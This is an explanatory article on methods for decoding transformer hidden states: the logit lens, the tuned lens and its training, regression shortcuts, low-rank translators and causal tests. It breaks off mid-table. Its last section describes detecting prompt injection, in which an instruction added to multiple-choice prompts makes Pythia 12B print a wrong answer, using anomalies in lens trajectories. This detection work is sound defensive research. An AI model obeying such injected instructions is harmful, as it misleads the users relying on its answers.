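# Tuned lens, future lens and patchscopes: methods for reading transformer hidden states

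## Hidden states and the logit lens

A transformer language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. The model has a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer passes a set of long vectors of unlabeled numbers to the next. The tuned lens, the future lens and patchscopes are methods for turning these vectors into words. Researchers use them to find out how deep in the network an answer forms and to look for information that never appears in the output. All three refine the logit lens, an older and cruder method that applies the model's last step to vectors from the middle of the stack.

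### What a transformer holds between its layers

A transformer processes text as tokens, each of which is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its largest version has 48 layers. These figures come from nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blog post that introduced the logit lens. An embedding matrix, with one row per vocabulary token, supplies a starting vector for each token of the input. In the largest GPT-2 that vector has 1,600 entries, and every layer returns a vector of the same length. A hidden state is the model's vector for one token position after one layer, so a text of 20 tokens produces 960 hidden states across the 48 layers.

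Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small feed-forward network, usually abbreviated MLP, then works on each position separately. For decoding, what matters most is how the layer delivers its result. It does not replace the vector it received. It adds to it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state that enters layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell(h_\ell)$ is everything the layer computes from it. Through attention, $F_\ell$ also depends on the hidden states at earlier positions, which the notation omits. A layer can remove something only by adding its negative. The running sum at a position is called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes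 to. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) points out that it is also a bottleneck. An intermediate result that a later layer needs has to travel through the residual stream, so it should be there for a decoder to find.

After the last layer, layer normalization subtracts the mean of the hidden state vector's entries, rescales them to a variance of 1, and applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. (Many newer models use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction.) The unembedding matrix $W_U$ then turns the normalized vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. Each token's logit is the dot product of the vector with that token's column in $W_U$, so it is higher the more closely the two align. Softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to produce probabilities.

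The output at each position predicts the token at the next position. The hidden states at a position therefore begin by representing the current token and end by predicting the next one, so the shift must happen somewhere in the layers between.

Some models use the same matrix for input and output, so the vector for "Paris" as an input is also the column that scores "Paris" as an output. GPT-2 ties its matrices this way. Meta's Llama 3 and EleutherAI's Pythia models learn separate input and output matrices, according to Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*. They compared each token's input and output vectors in an untied version of OLMo-1B and found an average cosine similarity of 0.012, which means the two were close to perpendicular.

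### Decoding before the last layer

Every hidden state has the same length, so nothing prevents a researcher from feeding an early one into the final two steps. That is the whole of the logit lens:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

What this shortcut leaves out becomes visible in a derivation by Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. Apply the update rule again and again from layer $\ell$ up to the last layer $L$, and the model's actual output logits are

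$$\text{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{\ell'=\ell}^{L} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big]W_U$$

The logit lens sets the sum of the later layers' updates to zero, so its reading is the prediction the model would give if those layers added nothing. After the final layer there are no updates left to drop, and the reading equals the model's output exactly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why models use words that a prompt forbids, checks this equality for every prompt. The sequence of readings from successive layers is called the prediction trajectory.

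The usual alternative at the time was the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on hidden states to predict a chosen label, such as a word's part of speech. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) note in their course material, *Lenses*, that probing a language model requires a separate probe for each layer and a set of labels fixed in advance. Belrose and colleagues also raise a concern from earlier work that a probe can rely on features of the hidden state that the model doesn't use in its own computation. The logit lens needs no labels or training, and its output is in the model's own vocabulary.

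The logit lens assumes that the middle layers use the same coordinates as the last layer. A toy example shows what happens when they do not. Suppose hidden states have two entries, the vocabulary has two tokens, and there is no normalization. The unembedding assigns Paris the direction (1, 0) and Rome the direction (0, 1). A middle layer stores "Paris" as (0, 3), and a later layer adds (3, −3). The final hidden state is then (3, 0), so the logits are 3 for Paris and 0 for Rome, and softmax gives Paris a probability of about 95 percent. The logit lens at the middle layer omits the later addition, so its logits are 0 for Paris and 3 for Rome, and it gives Rome a probability of about 95 percent. The middle layer already encoded the right answer, but the lens's output shows no sign of the error because it gives Rome as high a probability as the final layer gives Paris.

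The same toy case gives values for the measures by which researchers judge a lens:

- **Precision@1** is the share of cases in which the decoded top token equals the model's own top token. Rome is not Paris, so this case counts as a miss.
- **Surprisal** is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model's own output gives to the decoded top token. The model gives Rome 4.7 percent, a surprisal of 4.4 bits. Had Rome been a close second, the surprisal would have been low, and precision@1 would still have recorded a miss.
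- **KL divergence** compares whole distributions. For the model's distribution $p$ and the lens's distribution $q$ it is the sum over all tokens of $p \log(p/q)$, which is zero when the two are equal and comes to 3.9 bits here.
- **Perplexity** compares a prediction with the text that actually follows. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability given to the true next tokens, and it works roughly as a count of equally likely options. If the text does go on with "Paris", the lens has a perplexity of about 21 on that token and the model one of about 1.05.

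Three of these metrics compare the decoder's output with the model's final output, and perplexity compares it with the text. None of them directly measures what the hidden state contains, so a decoder can do well on all four and still miss an intermediate result that was never going to be the next token.

### What GPT-2 showed

Only experiments can show whether real models store things as the toy model does, and the first evidence from GPT-2 favoured the lens. nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, ran the largest GPT-2 on a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed the top token at each layer and position. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, words of the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses that moved steadily towards the final prediction, though some positions lacked some of these phases. After "We train GPT-3,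 an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" before settling on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", where the text has "billion", it showed "million" first and ended on a comma, which was the model's own mistaken prediction. By the middle layers, the eventual top token usually ranked high already, even where another token was still first.

The readings jumped away from the input at the first layer rather than changing gradually across the layers. After that layer, they were already closer to the final output than to the input, as measured by KL divergence. Readers objected that KL divergence is not a distance, and that measuring against the input might give a different result. nostalgebraist then did so and found a much smaller jump. Input tokens often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands among some 50,000 candidates. Rare tokens seemed to persist longest, although "G" and "PT"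 in the same passage did not fit that pattern.

One test in the post shows that the lens can rank a word low even when the model has the information to predict it. The test's first sentence gave one meaning of the word "plasma", and its second repeated the phrase "when people say", so the next word should have been "plasma" again. The model predicted it correctly, but the lens ranked the word low at that position until the last few layers. The model must have kept the word somewhere, presumably at the earlier position where it first occurs, in enough detail to copy it in the late layers. The post includes the caveat that the lens shows only some of what is going on.

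A model could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes while rotating its vectors at every layer, and the logit lens would then produce gibberish. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why training tends not to produce such a model. Each layer adds to its input, so leaving the coordinates unchanged is the easy default. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, also favours many small changes over a single big one. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* offers a third reason as a guess: many parts of the network have to use the same direction for a concept, and the direction that makes the model output the word is a natural one to converge on.

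Experiments support the picture of many small steps. Belrose and colleagues removed the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time and measured the perplexity of the remaining model. Only the first layer was essential; removing any other single layer barely raised perplexity. They also found that each layer's addition points, slightly but very consistently, in the direction that lowers the prediction error. Both results suggest that neighbouring layers represent information in similar ways. They do not justify using the logit lens in the lower half of a model, where it skips twenty or thirty layers at once and small shifts in coordinates can add up.

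A commenter on the 2020 post later pointed to a paper on BERT, Google's earlier text model, that had described essentially the same technique a few months before.

### Where the readings fail

The method soon met a model family on which it did not work. GPT-Neo is EleutherAI's open replication of GPT-3, and in 2021 nostalgebraist found that the lens extracted little of use from it. The remedy was an extended version that keeps the last layer:

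$$\text{LogitLens}^{\text{ext}}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell + F_L(h_\ell)]\,W_U$$

The intermediate hidden state now passes through the final layer before it is decoded. In the Paris example, this corrects the reading if the final layer adds (3, −3), but has no effect if an earlier layer does. This helped only partly on GPT-Neo. When Belrose and colleagues ran the 2.7-billion-parameter version on a sentence from a well-known machine-learning abstract, the readings made no sense before layer 21.

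The logit lens failed differently on BLOOM, a large multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of their layers, the top token was often the *input* token, the one the model had just read, rather than a plausible continuation of the text. For the 560-million-parameter BLOOM, the lens gave that token a very high probability at many layers and positions.

A more likely explanation is weight tying, the use of one matrix for both input and output embeddings. In a tied model, a hidden state that still contains much of its own token's input vector will score high on that token, because the vector lines up with itself. In an untied model, the lens could miss the same residue because input and output vectors are largely orthogonal, as *Representational Capacity* (2026) found across several models. Tying cannot be the full explanation, because GPT-2 is tied and its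 readings almost never look like the input. But it does mean that the input token's top ranking can reflect the matrices as much as the prediction, and that the kind of information the lens extracts differs between models.

Belrose and colleagues found a subtler fault, which they call bias, even in readings that look sensible. A lens is unbiased at a layer if, averaged over all positions in a large sample of text, it gives every vocabulary token the same probability as the model's final distributions do. It can still be wrong at any single position. If the model gives the comma 5 percent on average and the lens gives it 0.2 percent, the lens is biased against commas. The size of the bias is the KL divergence between the two average distributions.

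For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. At 4 bits, the lens typically gives the tokens the model favours overall about a sixteenth of the probability the model gives them. By comparison, the average outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. Pythia 160M is a much weaker predictor than a model 75 times its size, but it uses the vocabulary in nearly the same proportions. This rules out weaker prediction at early layers as a sufficient explanation for the bias, and points to the decoder or a mismatch between the decoder and the layer. However, the 4 to 5 bit figure comes from one model in a family already known to be difficult, and is not an estimate for transformers in general.

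Bias also undermines the most natural reading of a trajectory, as a prediction that the model revises layer by layer. A rational forecaster's revisions can't be predicted in advance, because the forecaster should already have made any revision that could be. With a biased lens, anyone who knows which tokens it underrates at layer 10 can predict, without looking at the text, that their probability will rise on average by the last layer. So when a token's probability rises steadily across layers, part of the rise may come from the lens's bias shrinking.

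These measurements date from 2023 and cover models that are small by current standards, but the logit lens still works poorly in the early layers of newer models. Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a question where the model had to work out "Mars" before answering "red". The lens showed both words in the upper layers, but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in lower ones. They still call it very useful in practice, because in the layers where it works it recovers much of the same content as their own, more elaborate method. Other studies avoid the lower layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between writing systems, applies the lens only to the last ten layers.

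The logit lens can miss a word that a hidden state already encodes. In the 28-layer model of *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the probability of the target word stays near zero up to layer 21 and changes only after that. The paper interprets this as evidence that the word is not yet active in the earlier layers. That may be right, but the probability could also stay near zero if those layers stored the word in different coordinates from the final layer. The lens can also highlight a word that the model does not end up predicting. *PatchLens* (2026) warns in an introduction for non-specialists that a token ranked first at layer 10 may be gone by the final layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists as one of the lens's basic limits that it shows only a correlation between a hidden state and a word.

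Patching is a causal test that replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with a vector from another run and measures the effect on the output. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) had Pythia 6.9B classify the sentiment of sentences as "positive" or "negative". They then copied the hidden state at the answer position into a run on a multiple-choice question with the options A to D. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. Beyond a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative", although neither was an option. The later hidden states evidently carried the answer in a form that the remaining layers could use. Because the experiment uses no decoder, a mismatch of coordinates can't distort this result.

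This kind of patching does not translate the hidden state into words. Patchscopes do so by inserting the hidden state into a prompt that makes a model describe it. The tuned lens keeps the unembedding but first applies a trained correction, with a separate one for each layer. In the Paris example, the correction would only have to swap the two coordinates.

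## How the tuned lens is built and trained

The logit lens replaces everything the later layers would have added with zero, a choice Belrose and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. If the later layers add roughly the same large vector at every position, whatever the text, then the final normalization and the unembedding were trained only on hidden states that include this vector. A hidden state without it can decode to nonsense even if nothing else about it is wrong.

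### From a constant to a matrix

The smallest repair is to use a better constant than zero. For each layer $\ell$, training finds one vector $b_\ell$, and the lens adds it to the hidden state before decoding:

$$\text{LogitLens}^{\text{debiased}}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the average of the missing updates. It has as many entries as the hidden state, and their values are the same for every text.

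In the Paris example, the middle layer stores "Paris" as (0, 3), and a later layer adds (3, −3). Setting $b$ to (3, −3) gives (3, 0), which correctly reads as Paris. But the same $b$ has to work for every word. Suppose the middle layer stores "Rome" as (−3, 0), and the later layer adds (3, 3) to reach (0, 3). No constant $b$ can read both words correctly, because the first entry of $b$ minus the second must be more than 3 for Paris and less than 3 for Rome.

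A matrix can. In this example the two words need the same quarter turn:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} y \\ -x \end{pmatrix}$$

It sends (0, 3) to (3, 0), which decodes as Paris, and (−3, 0) to (0, 3), which decodes as Rome. Swapping the coordinates would fix the Paris vector but send the Rome vector to (0, −3), which still decodes as Paris.

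With one learned matrix and one learned vector per layer, the formula for the tuned lens is

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The pair $(A_\ell, b_\ell)$ is the translator for layer $\ell$. The lens uses the model's own normalization and unembedding, which training leaves unchanged. According to the software documentation, FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens*, a translator is needed because representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from layer to layer. The matrix $A_\ell$ can undo a rotation or a stretch, and the vector $b_\ell$ can undo a shift.

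A translator works on one position at a time, while the layers it replaces also bring in information from other positions. For example, in the 2020 "plasma" test, no translator could recover the word from a hidden state that did not yet contain it.

### The drift between layers

To find out whether real models change coordinates with depth, Belrose and colleagues compared the layers of Pythia 12B. For each layer they computed the covariance matrix of the hidden states, which records how strongly every pair of entries varies together across positions. Layers that store the same information in the same coordinates should have similar covariance matrices. They measured the similarity of two such matrices $C_1$ and $C_2$ with

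$$\frac{\langle C_1, C_2\rangle_F}{\|C_1\|_F\,\|C_2\|_F}$$

This formula treats each matrix as one long vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The result doesn't depend on the matrices' overall scale, which matters because hidden states have different magnitudes at different layers.

Two entries of the hidden state, which appear at layer 4 and vary far more than the rest, dominated the comparison. Earlier research called such entries rogue dimensions and found that deleting one can badly damage a model. They also cause problems for the logit lens because they are distributed unevenly across layers. Layer normalization divides by the spread of the entries, so the two enormous entries shrink all the others, but only in hidden states that contain them.

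After removing the two outliers, the researchers found that the covariance matrices of hidden states at different layers became smoothly less similar as the layers got further apart. They call this representational drift. The covariance at the final layer often differed sharply even from that of the layers just before it, which is a problem for the logit lens because it decodes every layer as if it were the last.

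This evidence is indirect. A covariance matrix changes whether a layer moves existing information into new coordinates or adds new information beside it. The matrices therefore show that the layers differ statistically, but not that the representation of any particular word has moved.

### The training target

Training adjusts each translator to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_\ell)\big]$$

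where $p$ is the distribution the model finally outputs at a position, $q_\ell$ is the distribution the lens decodes from layer $\ell$ at the same position, and the average runs over a large sample of text. The target is therefore the model's own prediction, including its mistakes. After "model with 175", GPT-2 predicted a comma where the text had "billion". A lens trained on the true text would earn credit for "billion" and could learn to find it from cues that the model itself ignores. It would then be partly a predictor in its own right. With the KL loss, it earns credit for the comma. Belrose and colleagues describe this as distillation, the usual term for training one predictor to imitate another's full output distribution. It also means that any text will do as training data, without labels.

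The loss does not reward the lens for predicting better than the model. The lens may still use different features than the model does to reach the same prediction, and it takes causal tests to establish whether the features are the same.

When a hidden state is compatible with several final predictions, the tuned lens minimizes its loss by outputting their average. A flat distribution at an early layer therefore usually means that the translator cannot yet separate the possible outcomes.

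The loss also acts directly on the logit lens's bias towards some tokens. Leaving out the normalization for simplicity, the derivative of the loss with respect to $b_\ell$ is zero when

$$W_U(\bar q_\ell - \bar p) = 0$$

where $\bar q_\ell$ and $\bar p$ are the lens's and the model's distributions averaged over all positions. At the minimum, any remaining difference between the two averages must be orthogonal to every row of the unembedding matrix. If the lens underrated commas overall and some change in $b_\ell$ could correct that without making other tokens worse, training would make the change.

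### The training run

Every translator starts as the identity, with $A_\ell = I$ and $b_\ell = 0$, so before training the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues then train only the translators, running text through the frozen model. A single pass produces the hidden states of all layers and the model's final output distribution, which is the training target for every layer.

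The researchers trained each lens for 250 steps using stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum, which takes larger steps in directions where successive gradients agree. The learning rate started at 1.0 and fell linearly. Each step used 262,144 tokens in chunks of 2,048, for a total of about 65.5 million tokens, a small number by the standards of language-model training. They also clipped gradients to a norm of 1 and applied a weight decay of 0.001. Where possible, the text came from a held-out part of the model's original training dataset. For GPT-2 and BLOOM, which have no public validation set, they used the Pile, EleutherAI's large text collection. They tested each lens on 16.4 million separate tokens.

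Training a full set of translators takes under an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs. On a single A10, training the translators for Pythia 160M took 3 hours and 39 minutes, according to a training log in *pythia-160m-deduped* (Levmckinney, 2023).

Whether 250 steps are enough depends on the learning rate schedule. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained lenses for GPT-2 Small for 1,000 steps with a different optimizer. At step 250 the KL divergence was still 12 to 35 percent above its final value, but the learning rate was also still high, because it was set to fall over 1,000 steps. Their lenses for Llama 3 8B, trained with a schedule that ended at step 250, leveled off. A short run therefore seems adequate if the learning rate falls to zero within it, though somewhat longer training still improved the lenses for GPT-2.

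### The size of a translator

A researcher could train a new unembedding for each layer instead of translating hidden states for the existing one. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio did the equivalent for image classifiers in 2016. A new unembedding has $|V| \times d$ weights, where $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $d$ is the length of a hidden state, while a translator's matrix has only $d \times d$. Belrose and colleagues report that new unembeddings also needed considerably more training steps and larger batches, and often ended with worse perplexity.

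The saving in parameters depends on the ratio of vocabulary size to hidden-state width. The table gives parameter counts for one decoder per layer. Its last column shows translators restricted to a low rank, which have fewer parameters.

| Model | Layers | Width $d$ | New unembeddings | Full translators | Rank-64 translators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (largest) | 48 | 1,600 | 3.9 billion | 123 million | 10 million |
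| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 16.8 billion | 537 million | 17 million |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 84 billion | 5.4 billion | 85 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 265 billion | 33.8 billion | 266 million |

For Llama 3 8B, a new unembedding for each layer would add up to twice as many parameters as the model has, while the translators add up to about a fifteenth as many as the model has. But a translator's parameter count grows with the square of the model's width, so for a model with 405 billion parameters, the full set of translators is as large as a substantial language model. Optimizer state multiplies the memory needed for training.

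Two papers of 2026 reduce the cost by restricting the matrix to

$$A_\ell = I + BC$$

where $B$ is $d \times r$, $C$ is $r \times d$, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$. The translator can then change the hidden state in at most $r$ independent directions. Trimigno, Lombardo and Cagnoni (2026), in *Low-Rank Lens for Scalable LLMs Interpretability*, set $r$ to a thirty-second of the width, which cuts the parameters for OLMo 7B from 537 million to 34 million. They compared the result with full tuned lenses on OLMo, Qwen and Gemma models of up to 32 billion parameters. In each family, the two kinds of lens differed in KL divergence from the model's output by an average of 0.12 to 0.15 per layer. Pettyjohn and colleagues used a rank of 64 and trained 482 lenses for Llama 3.3 70B, attached to attention and MLP activations as well as to the residual stream. Together these have fewer parameters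 than a tenth of an ordinary full-rank set. The training still used about 360 hours of machine time in total, spread over 24 machines with four A100 GPUs each. Their run on the 405-billion-parameter Llama lasted eight steps, which proves that the software works at that size but does not produce a usable lens.

Researchers disagree on why low-rank translators work. Trimigno and colleagues analyzed trained full-rank maps for the OLMo family and concluded that the maps are intrinsically low-rank. The effective rank stayed below 3 percent of the width, but the participation ratio was near half of the width, which is weaker support. Pettyjohn and colleagues tested the claim on GPT-2 Small by cutting a trained full-rank translator down to its best rank-64 approximation. This kept only 59 percent of the squared size of the learned change and raised the final-layer KL divergence by 54 percent. A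 translator trained at rank 64 from the start came within 7 percent of the full-rank one. The models differ, so this does not refute the OLMo result, but the GPT-2 test is more direct because it measures how truncation affects the readings.

It also limits what a researcher can learn from the matrix. Two very different translators can give nearly the same output, because they need to agree only on hidden states that the model produces. A trained $A_\ell$ is therefore one workable conversion between layers, and its entries don't uniquely describe how the model's coordinates changed.

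Using a low rank does not reduce the memory needed to compute the loss, because the loss compares two distributions over the whole vocabulary at every position and layer. Pettyjohn and colleagues tried comparing only the tokens to which the model assigned the highest probability. With 256 tokens, peak memory on GPT-2 Small fell from 16.3 to 4.7 gigabytes, and the final layer's readings became only slightly worse. With 512 tokens, the KL divergence in the first four layers rose by 60 percent. The shortened loss ignores any probability the lens places outside the chosen tokens, and the lens is most likely to misplace probability in this way in the early layers. Adding a random sample of the remaining tokens, weighted to correct for the sampling, brought the KL divergence in the early layers nearly back to its original level and still halved the memory.

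### How well the trained lens reads

Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every depth they tested, across the Pythia models and on GPT-NeoX-20B. Its perplexity fell smoothly from layer to layer toward the model's own, and the curves varied less across independently trained models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the logit lens's predictions were unintelligible before layer 21, the tuned lens gave readable predictions in the earlier layers too, with much lower bias. For BLOOM 560M, the researchers trained tuned lenses both with and without the model's last layer kept in the decoder. Keeping that layer was an extension nostalgebraist had tried on GPT-Neo. The tuned lens outperformed the logit lens in both cases.

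A trained tuned lens should do at least as well as the logit lens on text similar to its training data, because the logit lens is one setting of the tuned lens and training starts from that setting and improves on it. The size of the gain on models such as GPT-Neo is more informative. It shows that their middle layers already held much of the final prediction in a form that a single affine map could extract.

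Early layers remain the hardest to read. In Pettyjohn and colleagues' experiments on GPT-2 Small, a rank-64 lens trained with the full loss averaged about 1.5 bits of KL divergence over the first four layers and 0.06 bits at the final layer. Full-rank lenses also did worst in the earliest layers. On instruction-tuned models of 27 to 32 billion parameters, Trimigno and colleagues found that precision@1 rose sharply after the middle of the network and passed 80 percent.

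### Using a translator where it was not trained

Using a translator trained for one layer to decode another tests the drift account more directly than comparing covariances does. Belrose and colleagues define the transfer penalty as the increase in cross-entropy loss (the logarithm of perplexity) when the translator for layer $\ell$ decodes layer $\ell'$. In Pythia 12B the penalties were mostly low, especially between neighbouring layers. They rose as covariance similarity fell, with a Spearman rank correlation of −0.78, where −1 would mean that the two always move in opposite directions.

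That figure is weaker evidence for drift than it looks. Similarity falls and penalties rise with the distance between two layers, so some correlation would appear even if covariance had nothing to do with the penalty. However, penalties were higher when a translator trained on layers with the two outlier dimensions decoded a layer without them than in the reverse case. Distance is the same in both directions and can't easily explain this difference, so the outliers probably account for part of the mismatch.

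Translators also transfer between versions of a model. Vicuna 13B is a chat model fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA 13B. The researchers combined the LLaMA translators with Vicuna's own unembedding and compared the result with a lens trained on Vicuna. They found no significant difference on a dataset of assistant conversations. On general web text, the copied lens was worse by at most 0.3 bits per byte. That is 1.2 bits for a four-byte token, so the loss at the worst layer is not negligible. The copied lens still did substantially better than the logit lens.

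Trimigno and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma 27B, Qwen 32B and OLMo 32B. They applied lenses trained on the base models to the instruction-tuned versions and compared them with lenses trained directly on those versions. KL divergence differed by an average of 0.06 to 0.13 per layer for full-rank lenses and 0.16 to 0.28 for low-rank ones. Instruction tuning evidently leaves most of the coordinates unchanged. A researcher can therefore train one lens on a base model and use it to compare its fine-tuned versions, though with less confidence if the lens is low-rank.

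### Linear shortcuts fitted to hidden states

Another group published a similar idea in the same month. Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, also learned a matrix that carries a hidden state to a later layer, but they fitted it to the later hidden state itself:

$$A_{\ell \to \ell'} = \underset{A}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_s \big\|A\,h_\ell^{(s)} - h_{\ell'}^{(s)}\big\|^2$$

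The sum runs over sampled sentences $s$, with one random position from each. The fit is ordinary linear regression without a constant term. The target layer $\ell'$ can be any later layer. The group used 9,000 Wikipedia sentences, so the method needs far less data and computation than the tuned lens.

The regression and KL objectives can give different readings of the same hidden state. Suppose a middle-layer vector in the Paris example can lead to two final hidden states. A third of the time it leads to (9, 0), which is almost certainly Paris, and otherwise to (0, 3), which gives Rome 95 percent. The regression loss is lowest when the lens predicts the average vector, (3, 2), which gives Paris 73 percent. The KL loss is lowest when the lens outputs the average distribution, which gives Rome 64 percent. Regression overrates Paris because the Paris vector is longer. Layer normalization, which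 the example omits, would not prevent this, because the averaging happens before it.

On the largest GPT-2, the fitted maps' precision@1 was more than 20 percentage points higher than direct decoding's up to layer 44 of 48, and it was between 28 and 45 percent in early layers. The difference was larger on BERT, which predicts a masked word from the text on both sides. Direct decoding almost never matched the model's top token in BERT's first ten layers, while the fitted maps matched it more than a quarter of the time from layer 3 on. Yom Din and colleagues also checked BERT readings by hand for 50 sentences at 25 depths each, and judged 85.4 percent of the words from the fitted maps grammatically plausible in the sentence, against 52.8 percent from direct decoding.

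Their experiments suggest why a map that uses only one position can do so well. In a 24-layer GPT-2, they replaced separate parts of each layer with linear approximations. Replacing attention, the only part that brings in information from other positions, did the least harm. They tentatively infer that most of the exchange between positions happens in the early layers, and that late attention matters only in more delicate cases. The "plasma" example would be one of these cases.

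Neither Belrose and colleagues nor Yom Din and colleagues have measured whether regression or the KL loss gives the better lens. Each group mentions the other's method and leaves the comparison to later work. The KL loss has the stronger rationale for reading a model's predictions, because it trains the lens to match the model's output distribution, which is what the reader sees. Regression is the natural choice when the translated vector will be fed into another layer. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) keeps the regression target but passes each vector through a bottleneck of 1 percent of its width, which makes the shortcuts much smaller.

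### Lenses for current models

Anyone with a model's weights can train a lens, but ready-made ones cover few recent models. The official collection, AlignmentResearch's *tuned-lens* on Hugging Face, includes GPT-2, Pythia, OPT, Vicuna and several generations of Llama. As of mid-2025, its newest addition was Llama 3 8B, in base and instruction-tuned versions. In *Lamma-3-8b*, levm uploaded a 2.1-gigabyte parameter file for each version.

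Community lenses are available for newer model families. chutommy's *Tuned Lenses* offers eleven for OLMo 3 7B, Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B v0.3, with two or three training texts for each model, so users can check whether a reading depends on the training text. Evidence on whether it does is mixed. When Yom Din and colleagues swapped maps between Wikipedia and news sentences, precision@1 fell by 5.5 to 8 percent on GPT-2 but by almost nothing on BERT. Pettyjohn and colleagues saw negligible differences in a preliminary trial with another corpus and did not pursue the question.

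The Jacobian lens, a 2026 method that needs no trained translator, already covers more models. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page lists ready-made versions for 36 models, up to a Llama with 70 billion parameters.

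## What tuned-lens readings show and where they mislead

A tuned lens could closely match a model's output without relying on the same features as the model's later layers. Belrose and colleagues therefore tested their lenses by altering hidden states and checking whether the lens's and the model's outputs changed in similar ways.

### Causal tests

Causal basis extraction searches for the directions in the hidden state on which a lens depends most. A direction is a unit vector $v$, and the component of a hidden state along it is their dot product. To erase a direction, the method replaces that component with its average over a dataset and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. It uses the average instead of zero because some components hardly vary and work as a constant, so setting them to zero would disrupt the output even though they carry no information about the text.

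The influence of a direction on a lens $f$ is the average change in the lens's output when the direction is gone:

$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(h) \,\|\, f(r(h, v))\big)\big]$$

Here $r(h, v)$ is the hidden state $h$ after the erasure of $v$. The test has four steps:

1. Search all unit vectors for the one with the greatest influence on the lens.
2. Search again among the vectors perpendicular to those already found, and repeat.
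3. Sort the directions by influence, since the optimizer does not always find the strongest remaining one.
4. Erase each direction from the model's own hidden states, at every position, run the remaining layers and measure how far the model's output moves.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.89. The scatter plot is more informative than the coefficient because it would show whether the lens relied on a spurious correlate. In that case, some directions would affect the lens greatly and the model hardly at all, and the researchers found none. Every direction affected the model by at least about 0.002 bits, including those with almost no influence on the lens. That is unsurprising, since later positions also use the hidden state through attention, which the lens does not take into account.

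The search begins with the lens, so it can reveal directions the lens wrongly uses but is a poor guide to those it misses. Influence also measures only the size of an effect, so a direction could have equal influence on the lens and the model even if erasing it made the lens stop predicting "dog" and the model stop predicting "Tuesday".

Belrose and colleagues used a measure called stimulus-response alignment to test whether the lens and the model respond similarly to the same change in a hidden state. They took the ten most influential directions at a layer and replaced the hidden state's components along them with those from a randomly chosen other text. The stimulus is the resulting change in the lens's output, and the response is the change in the model's output. Each change is a list of shifts in log-probability, one per vocabulary token, with more weight on tokens to which the model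 assigns higher probability. The alignment is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 1 if the same tokens shift in the same proportions in both, and negative if the shifts go in opposite directions.

In Pythia 160M, alignment rose with depth and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. Both test models are small, but the two experiments together support the limited claim that the tuned lens relies on features the model also uses, and that these features affect the predictions of both in similar ways.

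### What the trajectory is good for

Belrose and colleagues tested the prediction trajectory on three practical problems, including detecting prompt injection, an attack that inserts text into the input to make the model disregard its instructions. They gave Pythia 12B nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added instruction to print a particular wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded the log-probability of every answer option at every layer. They then fitted two standard outlier detectors to the trajectories from normal prompts only.

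The baseline uses no lens. It measures how far a prompt's hidden state at the middle layer lies from the hidden states of normal prompts, relative to their spread. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a detector rates a random attacked prompt as more anomalous than a random normal one. Chance is 0.5. For each lens, the table shows the better of the two detectors.

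| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Distance baseline | Accuracy, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 72.8% → 31.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5% → 24.7% |
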